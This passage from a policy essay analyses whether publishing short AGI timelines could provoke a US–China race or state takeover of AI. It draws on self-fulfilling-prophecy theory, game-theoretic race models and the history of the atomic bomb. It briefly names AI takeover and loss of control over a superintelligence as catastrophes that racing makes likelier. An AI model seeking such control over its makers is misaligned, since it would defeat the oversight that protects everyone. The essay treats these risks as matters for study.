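| B and C vote for X if they learn that A has chosen Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
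| B and C vote for X if they learn that A has chosen X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

Each reaction makes a victory for X more likely overall, so the prediction is weakly self-fulfilling. But depending on the reaction, the victory can become weaker evidence for the hypothesis, evidence against it, or stronger evidence for it. If the prediction were strongly self-fulfilling, the victory would be equally likely whether or not the hypothesis was true (a ratio of 1), so it would not be evidence either way.

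For AGI, the hypothesis might be that AI will soon automate most AI research, and the prediction that AGI will arrive by 2029. If the published forecast attracts investment that would speed up AGI whether or not the hypothesis is true, AGI arriving by 2029 is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it would have been without publication. It could even be evidence against the hypothesis if a government had promised to start a crash programme should private progress disappoint. But if investors add money only after seeing signs that the hypothesis is correct, AGI arriving by 2029 is stronger evidence for it than it would have been without publication.

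Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand would raise this to 80% with a likelihood ratio of 4, 75% with a ratio of 3 and 67% with a ratio of 2, but would lower it to 43% with a ratio of 3/4. So if AGI arrived early, nobody could fairly credit the forecasters without knowing who had reacted to the forecast and how. Looking at the route as well as the date would help, since a forecaster who expected automated research to cause the acceleration deserves less credit if a government spending programme caused it.

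### People who do not see their own part

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, also requires that at least some participants misunderstand what has happened. The depositors think they withdrew their money because the bank was failing, when the bank failed because they withdrew it. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the drivers understand why they do it.

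If the United States rushed to build AGI, saw China do the same, and concluded that China had been racing all along, that would meet Biggs's condition. The condition would not be met if American officials knew they were provoking China and went ahead anyway, although the race might be just as dangerous. The distinction matters because better intelligence or frank talks could correct a misunderstanding, but would do little to dissuade officials who understood the situation and still preferred to race.

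Biggs also asks why people act on a false belief instead of waiting for evidence. One reason is that waiting may do them much more harm than acting. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses little, but one who leaves them in a failing bank may lose everything, so withdrawing can be rational even if the rumour is probably false. A short AGI timeline makes waiting seem risky in the same way. But taking control of an industry is far more expensive than withdrawing savings, so officials have more reason than depositors to check the claim first.

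Self-fulfilling prophecies also seem to be rarer than their fame suggests. Biggs notes that most incorrect beliefs do not make themselves true. In experiments, researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils later scored above the other group's median on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate to begin with.

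Even the bank run is a doubtful example. Economic historians have found that runs could force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. During the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already financially different from those that survived. The equivalent for AI would be a technology so powerful that states would have taken control of it regardless of any forecast.

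### Can a public forecast still be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon the same year studied elections in which voters shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Both papers replied that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction.

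Let F be the published forecast and R(F) the outcome that follows. A forecast is self-consistent if F = R(F), meaning it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. The 1954 papers proved that at least one such forecast exists if the possible outcomes have upper and lower limits and R is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The horizontal side shows the forecast, the vertical side shows the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

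In the example above, suppose that AGI arrives 0.4 years sooner for every year by which the forecast precedes 2034. A forecast of 2029 leads to AGI in 2032, and a forecast of 2032 leads to AGI in early 2033. Only a forecast of 2034 is correct. If early forecasts instead delay AGI at the same rate, a forecast of 2029 leads to AGI in 2036, and 2034 is still the only correct forecast.

A sudden reaction can make more than one forecast self-consistent. Suppose that any forecast of 2030 or earlier triggers a crash programme that delivers AGI in 2029, and that later forecasts have no effect, so AGI arrives in 2034. A forecaster who published either 2029 or 2034 would be exactly right. Accuracy would therefore give no reason to choose between them, even though publishing 2029 would bring AGI five years sooner.

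Other reactions leave no correct date. Suppose a forecast of 2030 or earlier frightens governments into a pause that delays AGI until 2036, while any later forecast reassures them and companies build it in 2029. Any year the forecaster names will then be wrong. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

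Emergency decisions probably involve jumps, since a government either starts a crash programme or does not. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think the 1954 results rarely apply because smooth reactions are so unrealistic.

Forecasting a probability instead of a date can help. Let q be the published probability that AGI will arrive by 2030. Suppose that the chance of a pause is also q, and that AGI arrives by 2030 if and only if there is no pause. The true probability of AGI by 2030 is then 1 − q, so a forecast of 50% is correct, but it is also about as uninformative as a forecast can be. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that forecasts can match the frequencies of the outcomes they help to cause and still have the worst possible score for accuracy.

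Finding a self-consistent forecast is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. Nobody knows this for AGI. The forecasters behind the November 2026 update had badly misjudged the pace of AI progress less than three months earlier, and predicting how governments will react is probably no easier.

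An influential forecaster can also become more accurate by changing the world to fit the forecast, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering". According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Gordon Moore described his law of steady growth in the number of components on a chip as self-fulfilling. Rewarding AGI forecasters for accuracy could therefore give them a small incentive to make AGI arrive when they predicted. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests scoring methods that remove such incentives, and finds that prediction markets come close to self-consistent forecasts when each trader has little weight.

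### Three predictions in one story

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that AI would do all AI research by September 2027, that the United States and China would race, and that both governments would nationalise their AI projects. This scenario combines three separate claims, that AGI is near, that a race is under way, and that the state will take over, and publicity affects each differently.

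Publicity can attract money and talented researchers to AGI, but it cannot make a method work. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, and that talk of imminent AGI supports rapid investment and light regulation. If so, short timelines might bring AGI closer while limiting the state's role. But funding cannot explain every short timeline. As early as 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

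A race depends much more on what people believe, since a government may hurry only because it thinks its rival is hurrying. Palacio-Vera uses the term "trackers" for people who copy what they expect others to do. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though it would have been false if kept private. States are not quite like this, since they have their own intelligence services and their own reasons to hurry or hold back.

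In mid-2025, *Against racing to AGI* denied that a race to AGI had begun but acknowledged that the rhetoric had moved toward one. If that was right, talk of a race was premature but could help to create one. The paper also notes that *AI 2027* predicts a race without endorsing it.

### The forecast that the state will take over

Leicht argues that this last prediction is the self-fulfilling one. Leicht's essay responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht noticed that this plan assumed security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI, much as Aschenbrenner had a year earlier.

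Leicht thought the evidence at the time was weak. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about its civilian risks and benefits, although he could easily have called it a military victory.

In Leicht's account, preparing for a state takeover of AI helps to bring it about. The preparation starts when a few influential people say that a takeover is coming. Other policy organisations want to stay relevant, so they rewrite their proposals in terms of security. They work on how the state should take over and stop asking whether it should.

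Several groups also have something to gain. Leicht names the leading AI companies, which would face less competition, and firms that sell AI to the military. Defence contracts can support a company for years, and investors like to hear that more are coming. Safety advocates hope to win over Republicans, who show little interest in regulating a commercial product but might support making a strategic technology safe and reliable. Leicht suspects that others predict a takeover simply as a vivid way of saying that AI will be very important.

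These incentives give people a reason to predict a takeover whether or not one is coming. The prediction may still be true, and the people who make it may be sincere. Biggs notes that the most convincing advocates are often those who believe what they say.

A critic of Leicht could reply that the forecasters are only describing a trend. On this view, a state will want to control AI that becomes powerful enough to threaten it, and the people who expect this are not responsible for it. Leicht accepts that this may be right, and that state intervention would be almost unavoidable once AI reached some level of capability.

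Leicht's argument requires two forecasts that would each come true if people believed it, one that the state will take over AI and one that it will leave AI to private companies. If the reply is correct, there is only one such forecast. The number could also change as AI improves, because expectations might matter a great deal while the technology is weak and hardly at all once it is dangerous. Leicht does not identify an official who made a decision because of these forecasts, so the essay describes a plausible mechanism but does not show that it has operated.

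Like Merton, Leicht proposes questioning the belief that started the cycle, and argues that people who oppose a state takeover of AI should stop calling it inevitable. This is reasonable advice about a political choice that is still open. It is harder to apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a researcher who expects AGI in two years cannot honestly call it distant to prevent a race.

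### What forecasters say about their own influence

The *AI 2027* team anticipated the charge that they were trying to make their story come true. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "We emphatically are not doing this". They added that they hoped the events would not happen.

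The AI 2027 scenario was intended to change what people believed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get critics to explain in detail why they disagreed. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the arms race with China, according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The interview suggests that Vance connected the scenario with the rivalry it was meant to warn against, though it does not show that the scenario changed his mind.

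The authors' good intentions cannot settle whether the scenario did harm. Merton's depositors wanted to protect their savings, and they still destroyed the bank.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how timelines would change under different policies. The November 2026 update partly did this by making its forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Such a forecast can still be correct if governments act on the warning and delay AGI. It does less to prevent a race, because an official may remember the date without the condition.

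## Would a state that believes AGI is near speed up or slow down?

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how a state that believes AGI is near would act. They disagree about whether a self-interested state would race, mostly because their models differ in a few assumptions.

### A game between two states

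Suppose two states each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | t | 1 |

If racing alone is worth t and the rival holds back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth tp + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when t is below 3 and p is greater than 1/(4 − t).

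If t = 2, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both states would like to hold back but each worries about being the only one. If t = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back.

Warnings about AGI can change either number. Imagine a government that puts t at 2 and p at 60%, and so holds back.

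- A forecaster who stresses that the winner will dominate the world might raise t to 2.5. The government now needs p to be above 67%, so it races.
- A forecaster who stresses that China is only months behind, or that no time remains to set up inspections, might lower p to 40%. The government races even though t has not changed.
- A forecaster who stresses that the winner would probably lose control of its AGI might lower t to 1. The government then needs p to be only above 33%, so it holds back even if p has fallen to 40%.

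A forecast such as "AGI by 2028" does not change either number by itself. It affects the decision only through what officials infer from it, and they could naturally infer that it is too late to negotiate.

### How attractive is racing alone?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state becomes less secure if it does more safety work while its rival races. Both states therefore cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which leaves out the harm an AI disaster would do to the state itself.

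In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two premises behind most calls to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They then argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, as Aschenbrenner's critics have also pointed out. An AI able to overpower any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

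Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Given these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The payoffs are not estimates, so the 11% shows only that a state needs little trust in its rival to hold back if it thinks a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

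Another of their examples is less encouraging, because fear of losing control does not stop a race if fear of the rival is greater. In it, Washington believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival then builds superintelligence, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one.

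*Against racing to AGI* reaches its conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma. It starts with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. It then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and AI takeover. Racing would also undermine safety research. If it doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study the models at each level of capability, and finding a danger in testing would help little if competition kept the developer from stopping.

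The paper then lowers the payoff from racing alone, t, from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might bring little military power. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct only in a narrow sense, because with t = 3 a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better if there is any chance that its rival will race. The argument works only if t is below 3. The paper could reasonably have set it lower, since its tables leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival.

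Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down could also slow safety work, because researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, and those models may be able to do some of the research. *Against racing to AGI* accepts part of this but points out that better machine learning will not keep AGI away from criminals or stop the loser of a race from starting a war. Those problems need laws and agreements, which take time.

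### When everyone would share the disaster

A warning that AGI could kill everyone seems bound to make racing less attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI and the first to do so takes the whole prize. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the investment, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and D is the cost to each state if it is not. The average payoffs are:

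- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

With invented numbers, let V = 20, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. A state that deploys first loses 14 on average, and a state that lets its rival go first loses 20. If D rises to 1,000, the losses are 194 and 200, so deploying first is still better by 6. Tan calls cases like these, in which a rational state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, the "suicide region". When D is 100, the region covers any prize V between 12.5 and 37.5. When D is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not strike first can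 expect to survive, so the damage from a nuclear war counts against striking.

The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters, because unsafe AGI gives the winner nothing. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize would have to be worth more than 25, instead of 12.5, for deploying first to be better. So in this model, convincing officials that AGI would probably go wrong does more to restrain them than convincing them that the result would be terrible. A very short timeline could even restrain states, since Tan assumes that less time for safety research lowers π.

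The cancellation assumes that the disaster would hurt both states equally, that it is equally likely whichever state deploys, and that the winner takes nearly everything. The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the state does not.

Without that assumption, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example with D = 100, the outcomes for a state, from best to worst, are mutual restraint (0), deploying alone (−14), a mutual rush (−17 on average, if each state is equally likely to be first) and restraint alone (−20). The trust dilemma with t = 2 has the same order. A state should hold back if it sees more than about an 18% chance that its rival will, and if D is 1,000 the figure drops to about 1.5%. Tan's result therefore describes states that no longer expect each other to hold back. Tan makes this point when comparing the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon,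 who studied the choice before a race begins and found that a large enough loss from disaster makes cooperation stable.

Warnings of catastrophe can also backfire in Tan's model if a government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. When D is 100, preventing the rival's riskier deployment is worth 10, which covers the whole investment, so the government would deploy AGI even if the prize were worth almost nothing. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the feared disaster. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

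Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require developers to post a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. States could also agree to share the benefits. In the example with D = 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would eliminate the suicide region, although the loser would have to trust the winner to keep a promise it had the power to break.

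In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that the risk of a shared disaster can restrain both sides in a race. They model two companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company has moved ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed rate. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever.

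Whether the companies race depends on the risk of disaster. When it is low, both race. When it is high, perpetual racing is not stable because a company would do better to slow down, and both can instead keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either pattern can last, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Both would do better by keeping to the pace of safety research if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year. They might still race at that level of risk if each expected the other to.

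Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from Tan's because a pause can reduce the danger in their model. A rival that also fears disaster has its own reason to slow down, whereas in Tan's model the rival goes ahead and the danger stays the same.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both states pause out of self-interest if they both fear the catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In a middle range, the result depends on trust, and in another range the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

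Two of their findings should worry anyone who publishes short timelines. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level, and more tempting when they are sure that superintelligence is possible. A convincing forecast may increase both that certainty and the fear of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think the fear is growing, but much of their evidence concerns experts and the public, not heads of government.

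### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins.

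The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous because it lets teams see when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has no reason to think that slightly less safety will decide the race. If two teams know they are almost level, each can expect to win by being slightly more reckless than the other. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from true information. But they also found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

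Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They let luck matter too, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, a 65% chance if it is 6, and a 99% chance if it is 50. When information about capabilities is shared, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness was above about 6.

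Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefits of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviets had 4, compared with its own 40. But better information can also make a state speed up, as the United States did when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a close race that President Eisenhower had not been treating as urgent. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

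In discussing decisiveness, they suggest that states which expect rapid progress will usually also believe that a small lead decides the race. If so, a forecast of imminent AGI would encourage states to cut corners even if it never mentioned a rival. But a government could expect AGI in two years and still doubt that getting it a month before China would matter.

### The case for going faster

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a large enough lead to slow down when safety requires it. A two-year lead would let it spend six months fixing a dangerous model, which it could not do with a rival two months behind. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20%. Halving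 enmity would also help, lowering the chance of disaster with the smaller lead to 60%.

That result assumes that the leader spends its lead on safety, but a government hoping for dominance might not. The laggard also may not wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races to deploy risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard does not deploy unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap makes disaster more likely, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model.

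Katzke and Futerman raise a more serious problem. If a rival can steal American models, the United States will lose its lead. If the rival cannot steal them and believes that it is about to lose permanently, it may attack. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time for caution. Hiding the lead would avoid this, but they doubt that anyone could hide a project that used so much electricity and so many chips and researchers.

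Kreps makes a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the think tank RAND and Perry World House. Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that a faster and more open path to AGI would shorten the period before it arrives. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

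Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see roughly how far others have got. If AGI is only two years away, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so faster development could shorten it much less. Racing would also give governments a reason to hide their progress, and Kreps acknowledges that a state that is open while its rival is secretive could put itself at a disadvantage. The formal models support her views on openness more than her views on speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies have more trouble slowing down together if they can conceal new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

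In the same collection, Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger. The three leading American AI companies have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors relax theirs. The race models predict this kind of behaviour, although this example involves companies, not states.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Leicht was responding to a sabotage plan from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which is meant to make racing futile. *Against racing to AGI* explains that rivals would wreck any project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

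In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage lowers t, the expected payoff from racing while the other state holds back. If racing alone is worth 4 when it succeeds and 0 when the rival sabotages the project, a 50% chance of sabotage reduces t to 2. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

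*Against racing to AGI* says this might buy time but is unlikely to last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, leaving nothing obvious to attack. Projects could also become so well defended against hackers that only missiles would stop them, and a government might misjudge what was inside a building and strike the wrong one. The paper does not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

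The plan also requires both governments to believe that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, because a leader who thinks it is science fiction has no reason to threaten an attack or to expect one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore need officials to take warnings about superintelligence seriously, including the claim that it could bring dominance. In the simple game, believing that claim makes racing more attractive.

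### What decides the result, and who can observe it

| What matters | A state is more likely to race if... | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The value of winning alone | AGI seems to bring lasting dominance | Very little until AGI exists |
| Trust | The rival seems certain to race | Chips, electricity use and large data centres, but not new algorithms |
| The gap between the states | They are nearly level | Released models and test results, but not models kept in-house |
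| Decisiveness | A small lead seems to settle everything | Almost nothing |
| The effect of holding back | The rival would deploy something just as dangerous anyway | The rival's safety rules, if it publishes and follows them |
| Confidence in one's own safety | The state thinks its AGI would be safer | Leaders' statements |

Trust is probably the easiest of these for governments to improve, but experts disagree about how far inspections could help. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI, which would make a ban enforceable. Vaynman and Volpe, two other contributors to the RAND collection, think that military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to examine a state's military and commercial secrets. Tan adds that good monitoring would calm a race in its early stages but could make the laggard speed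 up at the end if it learned that its rival was about to finish.

The value of winning is harder to establish. Fearon, also writing in the RAND collection, argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block them all. If so, t is lower than advocates of racing suppose. But Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead them to attack first. Outsiders often learn what leaders believed only after governments release their records, which can take decades.

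## What followed when physicists warned of an atomic bomb?

The American records on the atomic bomb are now largely open and cover all four links of the claim. Physicists warned governments about a weapon that nobody could yet build. Officials came to believe them and to fear that Germany would build it first. The United States therefore rushed to build one in secret, though Germany turned out not to be doing so.

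### The attempt to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his 1935 proposal that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

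In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen.

By March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, and leading physicists in Britain and the United States supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. The French also feared losing credit and funding to competitors, and they doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting it. An inaccurate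 press release had also led them to think that the Americans had already published.

On April 22, 1939, the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Because the paper reported a measurement that other laboratories could use, the episode is better evidence about publishing technical results than about publishing forecasts.

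Secrecy worked better after war broke out. In 1940 Szilard and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee controlled all American publication on fission within weeks, without government involvement and over a year before the United States entered the war.

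### From a letter to a crash programme

On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with Szilard. It described the possibility of powerful bombs and, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it. Roosevelt replied 11 weeks later that he had set up a committee. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes this decision to a belief that the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

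The president quickly took the warning seriously and saw a rival as the danger, so the first two links held. But he took no exceptional measures. The committee did very little, and when Szilard raised the need for secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, gave a more precise warning. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for an explosion. They had no evidence that Germany was building a bomb, but thought it "quite conceivable" because the relevant data were public. They added that a plant for separating the uranium could be small enough to escape notice. They recommended starting production as soon as possible, because the only effective reply to a German bomb would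 be the threat of a similar one, and it would be too late to start work once Germany had a bomb. Officials who accepted this argument had little reason to be reassured by the lack of evidence of a German bomb project.

The memorandum led to a British committee, code-named MAUD. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but they served as consultants. The MAUD Committee (1941) recalled starting with "more skepticism than belief". In July 1941, 16 months after the memorandum, it concluded that a bomb was practicable and that the material for one could be ready by the end of 1943. It mentioned German efforts to obtain heavy water, but also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

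Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October. The president told him to move as quickly as possible but not to begin production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

| Date | Roosevelt's decision | Main reason or evidence on record | Time since Einstein's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Set up a committee | Hitler might get the bomb first | 11 weeks |
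| October 1941 | Speed up research | The British thought a bomb was feasible | 2 years 2 months |
| January 1942 | Approve a report confirming the British findings | A bomb looked feasible; the country was now at war | 2 years 5 months |
| June 1942 | Build production plants | Advisers forecast a bomb by early 1944 | 2 years 10 months |
| December 1942 | Commit to the full programme | Advisers forecast bombs in the first half of 1945 | 3 years 4 months |

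Roosevelt seldom wrote down his reasons, so the table mostly shows what his advisers told him. Reed notes that the official historians believe the fundamental decision was made at the October 1941 meeting. That was two months before Pearl Harbor, so the United States took the warning seriously before it was at war, although the expensive decisions came after the attack.

Bush's advice also shows how little the Americans knew about their rival. In *Bush-FDR Letter*, Bush (1942) told the president in March that "we may be engaged in a race toward realization," but admitted that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had taken no definite steps to find out. He was much more definite about the bomb, which now looked more powerful and easier to make. Technical promise may therefore have driven the programme as much as fear of Germany did.

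Some of that promise rested on estimates that were too low. An American committee estimated in November 1941 that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The complex that separated it, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion. The first uranium bomb also required about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, far more than the pound that Frisch and Peierls had calculated. Officials might have hesitated if the early warnings had been more accurate.

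### A race with one runner

Germany never started a bomb programme, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Its army took over uranium research in September 1939, but the whole effort cost about 10 million marks during the war, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. In December 1941 the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the army handed the uranium work to a civilian research council. By June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, was convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile.

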